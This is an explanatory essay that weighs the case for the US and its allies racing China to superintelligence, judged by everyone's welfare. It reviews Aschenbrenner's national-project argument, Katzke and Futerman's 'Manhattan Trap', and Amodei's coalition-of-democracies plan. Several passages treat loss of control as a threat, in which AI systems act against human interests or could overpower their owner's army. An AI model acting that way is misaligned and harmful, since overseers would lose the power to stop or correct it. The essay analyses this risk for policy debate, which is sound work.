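# Should democracies race to lead in advanced AI? Critiques from the standpoint of everyone's welfare

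## What it means to judge an AI lead by everyone's welfare

Since 2024, several influential writers and companies have urged the United States and its allies to secure a decisive lead over China in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the public argument concerns what that lead would do for the countries that hold it. Judging it by everyone's welfare means also counting what it would do for people elsewhere, and asking whether the world as a whole would be better off than under the alternatives. These include a Chinese lead, a close race with no clear winner, and an agreement under which the leading states slow down or build the technology together.

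A few terms recur in this debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes a possible transition in which cheap machines could take over almost all human labour, including scientific research, and early superintelligent systems quickly build more advanced ones. A state has a decisive advantage when its technological lead lets it overpower any rival. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop them. Lock-in means that a political order or a set of values becomes permanent, or nearly so, with the help of AI. Lock-in can happen even when every machine works as intended. The same paper notes that automated security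 and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or of wider elites.

At the end of 2026, no state holds a decisive advantage. American companies build the strongest models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

### Counting every person once

The impartial welfare standpoint judges an action by its effects on the wellbeing of all people, giving no extra weight to anyone's nationality. An early version appears in the story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), that the Greek philosopher Diogenes called himself a citizen of the world when asked where he came from. The modern version owes most to the utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. The reference page *Henry Sidgwick* lists, among the Victorian utilitarian's best-known lines, the maxim that one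 person's good is no more important than another's. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) also asked whose happiness should count, and favoured including every being that can feel pleasure or pain. The standard used here is narrower because it covers only people.

Philosophers call this kind of view strict cosmopolitanism, and Peter Singer is a well-known defender of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strict cosmopolitans hold that we have no stronger duty to help compatriots than to help anyone else. Moderate cosmopolitans accept a duty to help people everywhere but believe we also have special duties to fellow citizens.

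Insisting that everyone's welfare counts settles very little about what to do. The Stoics, who took up the idea after Diogenes, thought it fine to help some people far more than others if that was the best way to help human beings as such. Similarly, an impartialist could favour an American lead, even a large one, if it turned out to be the best available way to help people in Lagos and Chengdu as well as in Ohio.

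Foreigners here are all people who are not citizens of the leading state or coalition, including the people of China, who make up about a sixth of humanity. If a policy keeps new AI-designed medicines out of Chinese hospitals, the lost years of life count fully against it, even if the policy is worth having for other reasons. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, puts Americans at about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that the US government owned and ran would leave the other 95.8% without ownership or influence.

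### The partialist reply

Partialists reject the starting point. They think people owe more to their compatriots than to strangers abroad, and that a government which forgot this would be failing at its job. In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, the political philosopher David Miller defends this view against a critic, Nils Holtug, with the case of a Swede who pulls a fellow Swede out of the water first. On Miller's account, the rescuer recognises someone to whom he has a commitment, and whom he would expect to do the same for him, whether or not they share any tastes. Miller also argues that unchosen features such as nationality can still be relevant to what we owe each other. *Is Patriotism Immoral?*, however, examines several recent arguments for favouring one's own nation and rejects them all.

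Advocates of an American lead in AI seldom say that only Americans count. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies share AI's benefits with the countries that support it. Advocates of a government-led American project also appeal to the safety of the free world. Since they claim that people outside America will gain too, it is fair to judge their proposals by whether those people would.

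Even a committed partialist should accept a second reason. Priority for compatriots is mostly a rule about whom to help, and it does much less to justify harming foreigners. *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) points out that customary international law often permits states to treat their own citizens worse than foreigners. A government may conscript its citizens, dam the rivers they live on and let factories foul their air, but it may not do these things to people across the border. Goodin gives the example of American law, which capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million. If a Chernobyl-like accident at the Fermi reactor in Detroit had spread pollution to Canada, the cap would not have limited what Canadians were due under international law. A race to build superintelligence is similar to the reactor case, because the concern is much more about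 harming foreigners than about failing to help them.

An advocate of the lead can answer that if America shut its reactor, somebody else would run one with fewer safeguards. That may well be right, but it is a factual claim about danger to everyone, and a partialist would have to test it the same way an impartialist would.

Goodin's account of why states look after their own citizens also leaves less room for national priority than one might expect. Goodin compares states to lifeguards. On a crowded beach, it is better to appoint one lifeguard than to have a hundred swimmers rush in together. Similarly, the general duty to protect everybody works better when each state is responsible for a particular set of people. When a person's assigned protector cannot or will not protect them, the duty falls back on all the others.

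Miller's position is harder to reconcile with strict impartiality, but it comes closer on the sharing of new technology. Miller denies that justice requires equality between nations, and asks only that everyone have a minimally decent life. Holtug challenged this view by imagining a society that discovers vitamins which extend life to 400 years and refuses to share them with people who already live decently. Miller replies that such a discovery could change what counts as a decent human life on both sides of the border, and so raise the minimum. If AI produced medicine on that scale, a partialist like Miller would have grounds to call hoarding it unjust.

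### Bostrom's common good principle

The best-known statement of an impartial aim for advanced AI is the common good principle in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, the principle is that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", guided by moral ideals that most people share.

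In later work, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give a reason to consider everyone's welfare that does not depend on utilitarianism. Everyone alive bears the risk of a dangerous transition to superintelligence, including people who never agreed to it. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Because she shares the risk, fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. She could not be compensated after a catastrophe, because she would be dead, and quite possibly so would whoever owed her the compensation. Her own government can do almost nothing about a system built in California or Hangzhou, so Goodin's reasoning about lifeguards would make her safety partly the responsibility of the states that can.

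Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that nobody would want as a general rule, such as telling two actors to attack each other more when special circumstances give them more reason to harm each other. Advising both Washington and Beijing to "win the race" comes close to failing the same test. Advocates of a democratic lead can reply that their advice is only for the better-governed side. That reply is only as strong as the evidence that this side would govern better, for foreigners as well as for its own people.

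Almost everybody has reason to agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while nobody knows who will build it, just as people buy insurance before they know whose house will burn. An article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argues that the expectation of common benefit should be in place before anyone has a strong selfish interest in flouting it. American companies are ahead in 2026, so it is already easier to tell who would have that interest than it was when Bostrom wrote.

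Critics of the race are not a single school, and few describe themselves as impartialists. Some argue from global welfare, while others argue from American security or warn that a race would destroy the winner along with everybody else. An impartialist can use the premises of this second group without sharing their loyalties. Even *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* does not argue for any fundamental ethical theory and instead looks for recommendations that people with many different values could accept.

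### Four quantities and one expression

For an impartialist, the arguments on either side matter through what they imply about four quantities: the chance of catastrophe, the value of the future under each possible leader, the share of the gains that reaches foreigners, and the chance that an agreement succeeds. They fit together roughly like this:

W = a(1 − p₁)V₁ + (1 − a)(1 − p₂)(V₂ + sG)

W is the expected welfare of everyone under a given strategy, with a catastrophe counted as zero. The chance that states reach an agreement and keep it is a. If they do, p₁ is the remaining chance of catastrophe and V₁ is the value of the future that follows. If they do not, somebody leads, and p₂ is the chance of catastrophe on the way there. V₂ is the value of the future under that leader, not counting any new wealth or medicine that reaches foreigners. G is the value to foreigners of sharing fully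 in those gains, and s is the fraction they actually get.

In words, the world gets either the future under the agreement or the future under the leader. The value of each is reduced by the risk that people don't survive to see it, and the leader's future is worth more the more widely the leader shares. A fuller version would calculate the value of the leader's future separately for an American-led coalition and for China, and weight each by its chance of coming first. The case for racing gets much of its strength from that weighting.

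In an invented example, a leader's future with full sharing is worth 100, of which 60 is G. A leader who runs a 10% risk of catastrophe and shares half of what foreigners could gain has an expected value of 63. A leader who runs a 30% risk and shares everything has an expected value of 70. So withholding half of the foreigners' gains can do more harm than tripling the risk. But if unequal sharing fades over the generations while extinction does not, more of the total belongs in V₂, and the order can reverse.

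**Catastrophe.** The chance p₂ covers both unsafe AI and war, and race risk is the part of it that comes from states competing to be first. On the AI side, Bostrom and colleagues describe how rivals in a hurry spend less on safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and avoid control methods that make a system slower or more expensive to run. People who agree about nationality can still disagree about how heavily to weigh the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the interests of people who already exist and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. On those terms, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's argument is about speed and doesn't give any particular nation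 a claim to go first.

**The leader's future.** A first mover with a decisive advantage might determine everything that comes after, so V₂ has the widest range of the four. That future could be very good or terrible, even if the leader starts as a democracy. Bostrom and colleagues allow that it may be better for some actor to have such an advantage if the world would otherwise fail to contain a cheap technology capable of destroying it. But Bostrom also notes that only a few congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president on Roosevelt's death.

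**The foreigners' share.** Here s measures welfare, and money is a poor guide to welfare because an extra thousand dollars does far more for a poor family than for a rich one. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year. A sufficiently rich state might give everyone an excellent life for 0.1% of its income. Going from no share to a small one would then matter most, so a small binding commitment could be worth more to foreigners than a large promise that the leader is free to drop.

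The distribution of ownership gives some idea of how exposed they would be without one. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates that ownership of a nationalised American project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96 if every citizen held an equal stake and no foreigner held any. The figure for worldwide share ownership today is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

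**Agreement.** Signing an agreement does not ensure that it succeeds. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, most of the gains from a joint project would come from two features: it would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and it would limit the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Those conditions are demanding, so the chance of a successful agreement may be small. That chance also depends partly on what the leading states do. A government that openly seeks a decisive advantage gives its rival less reason to trust a treaty, while one that has fallen behind may have little to bargain with. In the invented example, if an agreement were worth 95 and the future under the ungenerous leader 63, each drop of ten percentage points in the chance of agreement would lower the expected value by 3.2. Racing would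 have to make up for that loss through lower risk, a better leader or wider sharing.

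## The 2024 case for a US national AGI project

The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked until spring 2024 on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent AI (making it do what people intend). That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the decade ahead. Its chapters on geopolitics treat a lasting agreement with China as close to hopeless. If that is right, *a* in the expression above is near zero, and what matters is who leads and by how much. Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies to lead by about two years. He expects a national AGI project to achieve this, with the US government leading a programme to build superintelligence before China does. He was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same forecasts. Kannegieter (2024) gave this as one reason to examine the argument closely in *AI Timelines and National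 Security*.

### From superintelligence to a government project

Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve one another very fast, in what he calls an intelligence explosion. Whoever owned them would then command billions of automated scientists and engineers. If these worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that even nuclear weapons would not protect a country that had fallen behind. Better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage its warheads, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile it could fire. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, a lead of months might be enough to give a country this advantage.

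The case for racing depends heavily on this claim, which nobody can test yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, the leader would have no decisive advantage, and the reason for racing would be much weaker. Rendall and his co-authors are less sure that anyone can tell, and compare people considering the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

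The essay then argues that China could win. For the price, Huawei's best AI chip of the time was two to three times worse than Nvidia's, which Aschenbrenner considered a nuisance rather than a barrier. In a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could probably build bigger data centres. American laboratories had better algorithms, but their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal those algorithms and perhaps even the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. China could then run its own intelligence explosion with less caution and overtake the United States.

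On this account, a Chinese victory would be so bad because it could lock in dictatorship. A dictator with robot soldiers who never disobey and AI that checks every citizen for signs of dissent would have little to fear from anything that has ended past dictatorships.

The size of the lead matters for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader might have to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. The safety margin is the part of the lead that can be used to slow down in this way. A leader that is two years ahead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. A two-month lead is too short for such a stop, and Aschenbrenner expects that both sides would then race through the most dangerous period without pausing.

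Aschenbrenner argues that an agreement to slow down together would not hold. By the time both governments take AI seriously enough to fear it, they will also see that the winner could dominate the loser, and breaking out of a treaty would be too tempting. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few hundred more gained little. He thinks a treaty against superintelligence would be more like a ban on all warheads, under which a secret crash programme could put one country in charge.

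The next chapter, *IV. The Project*, argues that the government would have to take over because private companies cannot keep out a determined Chinese intelligence service and no chief executive should hold a weapon that could overthrow the state. Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028. His main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that the project will come whether or not anyone likes it.

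An impartialist should take this argument seriously. If a race is coming regardless, a close one is the most dangerous for everybody, and a wide American lead might lower the chance of catastrophe. But the argument depends on several uncertain claims all being true and on the winner behaving well.

### The Gulf War, counting all the dead

*Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no more troops or tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

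Losing only 292 people was a remarkable military success for the coalition, but a measure of welfare also has to count the Iraqi dead, who numbered between 68 and 171 for each coalition death. Many of them were conscripts who had no say in Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. Superior technology protected the people who had it, but it also made it easier for their governments to choose war, because a government that expects to lose 300 soldiers will fight over things for which it would never risk 30,000.

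But the 1991 Gulf War also freed the Kuwaitis, whose welfare counts too. Wars between evenly matched armies can be far worse. The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s lasted eight years and killed hundreds of thousands. A large enough lead might deter wars altogether. After the coalition liberated Kuwait, the Iraqi army could no longer have stopped it from going on to Baghdad. The coalition's leaders chose not to, and people on the losing side of a decisive advantage depend on such choices.

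### What foreigners would be offered

Aschenbrenner's two chapters describe possible offers to three groups of foreigners. The descriptions are brief, so the table includes everything each group would get.

| Who | What they would get | What they would give |
|---|---|---|
| Close democratic allies | A part in building superintelligence, and perhaps a say in its use against others | Talent, chips and industry, pooled with America's |
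| Other countries, including non-democracies | A share of the peaceful benefits, and a promise that America will not use superintelligence offensively against them | No superintelligence projects of their own, safety commitments, and limits on technology with both civilian and military uses |
| Defeated rivals, above all China | Non-interference in their affairs, and a share of the peaceful benefits | Acceptance of non-proliferation and safety rules |

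The United States would make the offer to rivals only once it was clearly going to win, because Aschenbrenner thinks they would not have to negotiate before then. Civilian uses in general would wait until the initial danger had passed. The plan specifies no amounts or dates, and it includes no body to which a country could complain if it did not receive its share. The fraction of the gains that reaches foreigners, *s* in the earlier expression, could therefore be almost anything.

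Under the bargain, American military power would hold other countries to non-proliferation, as Aschenbrenner believes it has done with nuclear weapons. But a country that had given up its own project, and whose nuclear deterrent no longer worked, would have no way to punish the United States for breaking its word. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear how the plan would get that far. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either frighten China into accepting its rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses.

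Aschenbrenner relies on American institutions to restrain the US if it leads in AI: the courts, Congress, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He points out that the US military could already seize power at home, and doesn't. That is a fair point about Americans, who can vote and sue, but most foreigners can do neither in the US. His own account of dictatorship also depends on robot soldiers that never refuse an order. An American president might one day command such soldiers too, which makes the generals a weaker safeguard than they seem.

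Allies could be a better check. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent. Japan and South Korea would have real bargaining power while the project needed their part of the chip supply chain, but much less once robot factories could replace it. Rendall and colleagues mention a more speculative possibility, that advanced AI might let states make commitments they cannot break. The problem would be quite different if engineers could build a promise into the leader's systems in a way that China could inspect, but Aschenbrenner's plan doesn't include this.

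The promise to share money is the easiest to believe. On the figures from Bostrom and colleagues, sharing would cost a very rich state so little that mild goodwill might be enough. Goodwill is much less reassuring when the worry is coercion, and foreigners would also be negotiating when they had least to bargain with. A rival that foresaw this and doubted the promise would have a reason to attack beforehand. Aschenbrenner admits in a note that there would be a period when each side had a strong incentive to disable the other's computing centres.

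The promise of non-interference raises a separate problem because it is made to governments. The reason for beating China was that its rulers might use AI to make their power permanent, yet the deal would leave those rulers in place and give them the peaceful products of superintelligence. Limits on military technology might not cover systems for watching and sorting citizens. Aschenbrenner himself cites the internment of a million Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and an American victory could make the government that interned them more secure. An advocate can fairly reply that the alternative, overthrowing a nuclear-armed government, might kill far more people. That may justify the deal, but the American lead would then do less for people living under dictators than the argument suggests.

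### The pluralist defence

Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are. His case does not rest on American values being better. He wants to preserve what lets societies find and correct their mistakes, such as experiment, competition and dissent. A dictatorship with superintelligence could permanently suppress all three.

This is about as impartial as a defence of an American lead can be, since a farmer in Bihar has as much reason as a voter in Ohio to want a future in which mistakes can still be corrected. But it also implies that the winner's own mistakes must be correctable. That requires people outside the centre of power who can say no, and a decisive advantage would leave people abroad unable to do so. Correction would then have to come from inside the United States, where most of the people affected cannot vote. Aschenbrenner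 acknowledges that anyone who holds such power will face a terrible temptation to impose a grand plan on humanity, and he hopes that Americans will instead rely on the wisdom of their constitution's framers.

The defence would be more exact if it were limited to a lead just large enough to slow down safely and too small to dominate. But nobody knows how to stop at such a lead, and in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of a few months might be enough both to slow down safely and to dominate.

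### Whether the argument creates its own race

The essay's critics have attacked its framing as much as its forecasts. They draw on securitisation theory, a school in international relations which holds that societies decide what counts as a security threat. Someone with authority declares that survival is at stake, the audience accepts it, and measures that nobody would normally tolerate become possible. Nathan Sears, in a 2023 doctoral thesis, used the theory to ask why great powers so often fail to address threats to all humanity. In his cases, which run from atomic energy to the ozone hole, the view that humanity is in danger and needs shared restraint competes with the view that the nation is in danger and needs strength. Sears found that efforts to protect humanity failed when the national view prevailed, as it did in the 1940s, when plans for international control of atomic energy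 collapsed.

On this view, Aschenbrenner is mistaken to say he is only describing the future, because telling officials that the nation's survival depends on superintelligence makes a national project more likely. Chinese officials can read the essay too. Five months after it appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, although nobody has shown that the essay was the cause. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations tied to the United States. Kannegieter recalls that the domino theory helped take America into the Vietnam War, and warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in an existential contest can justify nearly anything. Kannegieter also thought AGI by 2027 unlikely because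 the models of 2024 could not reason. Later models have made that objection out of date, but the warning about Vietnam doesn't depend on it.

The best reply to the critics is that AI has real military value, however people describe it. American officials ignored warnings about the atomic bomb for two years, but the Manhattan Project still went ahead once the physics was clear. Sears's cases can also be read differently. Countries managed to protect the ozone layer, but its depletion gave no country a weapon. Perhaps the national account prevails mainly where a technology gives one state power over another, and restraint would have been hard in those cases whatever language people used. That leaves the critics with the smaller but still useful claim that talk of national survival can sway an undecided government.

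The case for building also depends on what a government means by survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction will build. An impartialist need not think the two are equally bad. If a Chinese project would carry the same 10% risk, and a world with American superintelligence under control would be no better or worse than a world without any, then holding back is better for humanity as long as life under Chinese dominance would be worth more than about 56% as much as life in either of those worlds. The answer therefore depends on how bad Chinese rule would be, and people who argue in terms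 of national survival make that judgement without stating it.

### Whether American dominance would bring peace

A related objection is that a US lead, even if achieved, might make the United States safer without making the rest of the world safer. Other states tend to band together against a dominant power, and some theorists think war is most likely when the ranking of great powers is changing. Dominance also gives a country less control over others than one might expect. In the 1990s, the United States had no serious rival, yet it pulled out of Somalia and could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. If it lost allies and trade ties during the race, threats might be its only way left to enforce safety rules.

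Aschenbrenner describes the nuclear precedent as the only path shown to work, but it is a shaky precedent. The Soviet Union erased the United States' nuclear lead, and Aschenbrenner himself says the world got through the Cold War with too much luck. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year would add up to about 63% over a century.

Defenders can reply that the last figure is an argument against long stand-offs. A decisive American advantage would end the stand-off, whereas a balance between two superintelligent powers might continue it with worse weapons. They can also say that America in the 1990s is a poor guide, because it held back in Somalia when intervention led to deaths and wore down public patience, and machines would reduce both problems. But even if these replies answer the objection about dominance, the one about enforcement remains. A modest lead may be too weak to impose safety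 rules on anyone, while a lead strong enough to impose them everywhere would also free the leader to ignore its own promises.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who believes both premises should be afraid to race.

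The most immediate danger is war. If an American project would make China's nuclear deterrent useless, Chinese leaders should see it as a threat to the state's existence. They might try to stop it with a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. In war games about a race to advanced AI, players who fall behind regularly end up in direct military conflict with the leader. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. America might hide its progress, but that would be very hard given the size of the buildings and their demand for power. Or China might think it could win, but that requires a race so close that the safety margin disappears. Security against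 spies creates a similar bind, because letting Chinese spies through helps China keep pace, while stopping them gives it more reason to attack.

The next danger is loss of control. The authors take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that it is more likely and more severe if advanced AI would give its owner a decisive advantage. A system that can defeat every army on Earth could also defeat its owner's army. And a lead would probably be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, leaving engineers the least time to develop new methods of control.

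If the project succeeded, the few people running the winning system would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner argues that a constitutional government is a safer owner than a company. This is plausible, but he relies on Congress and the courts to check the project, and they would have little chance to do so if it were built quickly and in secret.

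Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give it enough confidence. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 9, the state needs to be more than 50% confident, and above 10 it should always race. Using a fuller model, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that when rivals are nearly level and the winner takes everything, a race is the only stable outcome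 unless both fear catastrophe enough.

Inspection may also become harder. Katzke and Futerman count on a superintelligence project needing enormous, visible data centres, but they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

The strongest reply to the trap is that governments need not be either fully alert to superintelligence or oblivious to it. China's leaders could take AI seriously enough to spend heavily on it, yet not believe in superintelligence firmly enough to bomb a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over what looks like harmless computing, and think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That seems right for the early years of a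 race, but it is less reassuring about the end. They also think an attack becomes more likely once the other side's AI is evidently in an intelligence explosion, and Aschenbrenner's plan would have America make its offer at about that moment.

Katzke and Futerman object to the part of Aschenbrenner's plan meant to put rivals at America's mercy. They do not object to every American lead, and they say the US can keep a general advantage in technology without racing to superintelligence.

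### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his predictions, so they can be checked. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard based on evidence up to May 2026, finds that his predictions about technology were much more accurate than those about politics. He correctly predicted that models would improve by spending longer on each answer and that electricity would become the main limit on American data centres.

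The national project has not happened. By May the AI laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. At the end of the year the leading American developers are still separate, competing companies. Some of what he foresaw arrived in weaker form. A November 2025 executive order, the Genesis Mission, used the language of the Manhattan Project and directed the national laboratories to work on AI for science. Defence contracts also grew, including one worth $200 million for Anthropic. His deadline for the full project runs to 2028, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

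On security, Washington often did the opposite of what Aschenbrenner expected. He wanted the biggest computing centres on American soil and asked whether anyone would have run the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that in November 2025 the Trump administration approved 70,000 advanced chips for two companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The administration also loosened export controls, the legal limits on supplying advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models to other countries. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25%. Rendall and colleagues see such decisions as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. They add that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, which fits poorly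 with Aschenbrenner's expectation that Washington would use its lead to work on safety.

Aschenbrenner was right that China could compete, since its best models are only some months behind. He also told readers to assume an all-out Chinese effort, but the evidence for that is much thinner. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. Some Chinese companies do have that aim. Roussel and colleagues cite the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, who announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A government effort could be secret, and Beijing could still change course, perhaps because it believes that Washington is racing. But restraint looks pointless in Aschenbrenner's argument because he claims China will race whatever America does, and so far that is among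 the least well supported of his forecasts.

The US lead over China also falls well short of the two years Aschenbrenner hoped for. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the true lead may be larger than it looks. If it is only months, the six-month pause he thought might be necessary would use up most or all of it.

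## Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies

In October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Dario Amodei published a plan with much the same aim of giving democracies a clear lead over China. His company, Anthropic, develops the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in how the race goes. The plan takes up only a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about the good that AI could do within five to ten years. It still gives an impartialist more to test than Aschenbrenner's essay does, because Amodei describes what people in poor countries might gain and what their governments would have to do in return.

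### From a lead to a bargain

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work on their own for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. He thinks democracies need the upper hand when such systems arrive. His best guess at how to get it is the entente strategy, a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

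In Amodei's proposal, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, which he calls the "stick", and would offer a share of AI's benefits, the "carrot", to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off taking the same bargain and giving up the competition, since they would receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe.

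Aschenbrenner would have the US government take over the laboratories, while Amodei would leave them in private hands and have them work closely with democratic governments. Aschenbrenner would also have the United States wait until it is clearly winning before making its rivals an offer, but Amodei's coalition would recruit undecided countries during the race. Those countries would have more to bargain with, because the coalition would still value their minerals, engineers and data centre sites.

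Amodei hopes that even a temporary lead might become durable and bring about an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Lithuanians gained their freedom that year, but male life expectancy in Russia fell by about six years between 1991 and 1994, and no outside power stopped the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. Democratic supremacy helped some foreigners a great deal and did very little for others whom the leading states had no strong reason to help. Making that supremacy permanent would also be a kind of lock-in, though milder than a permanent dictatorship if voters could still change policy.

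The two plans differ most in what they would do for people living under dictators. Aschenbrenner's bargain promised rivals non-interference. Amodei wants the leading democracies to win the "information war" by providing AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines giving every dissident a superhuman version of Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević. This offers more to the subjects of a dictatorship, but their ruler would have to stop competing in return for benefits that the coalition expects to weaken his hold on power. A ruler who understood this might well refuse. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy even from the standpoint of American security.

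### The gains for poor countries

Amodei makes his largest promises to foreigners earlier in the essay, in the part on poverty. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI made rich countries richer and healthier but did little for poor ones.

Amodei is most confident about health. Centrally planned campaigns wiped out smallpox and have nearly wiped out polio and guinea worm, and he expects AI to plan such campaigns better than people do. New biology could also make them simpler. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine is much easier to deliver than a drug that patients need every time they fall ill. Altering or infecting mosquitoes so they no longer carry disease would take a few central decisions, with no need to reach millions of patients one by one. He guesses that perhaps half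 of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, and he thinks a good goal would be for the developing world to be substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today.

He has more doubts about growth, because corruption and weak institutions limit what good advice can achieve, and automation may prevent countries from developing through factory work as earlier ones did. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years.

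That would take ten years, and probably a little longer. An income of $2,000 growing at 20% a year reaches about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's present level. If the population keeps growing at about 2.5% a year, the figure per head after ten years is nearer $9,700. That would still be almost a fivefold rise for more than a billion people. If American income per head grew by 10% a year over the same period, it would reach about $195,000, so the gap in dollars would more than double. But the African gain would improve welfare far more, because the first few thousand dollars buy food, clean water and schooling.

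If Amodei is even roughly right, *G* in the earlier expression, the value to foreigners of sharing fully in the gains, is enormous, and most of it would go to people in poor countries. Much of it is also cheap to provide. A vaccine, for example, costs far less to copy than to invent. The coalition's terms for sharing therefore matter a great deal.

### What the condition costs

The two parts of the essay are hard to reconcile. In the part on poverty, Amodei speaks of promises of dignity and equality that "we owe to every human being on earth", but in the next part he offers AI's benefits in exchange for political support. People do not usually demand something in return for what they already owe. Amodei never says whether this offer includes the medicines he hopes for. Without them, the offer is smaller than it seems, but if they are included, children could go without malaria vaccines because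 their government does not support the coalition.

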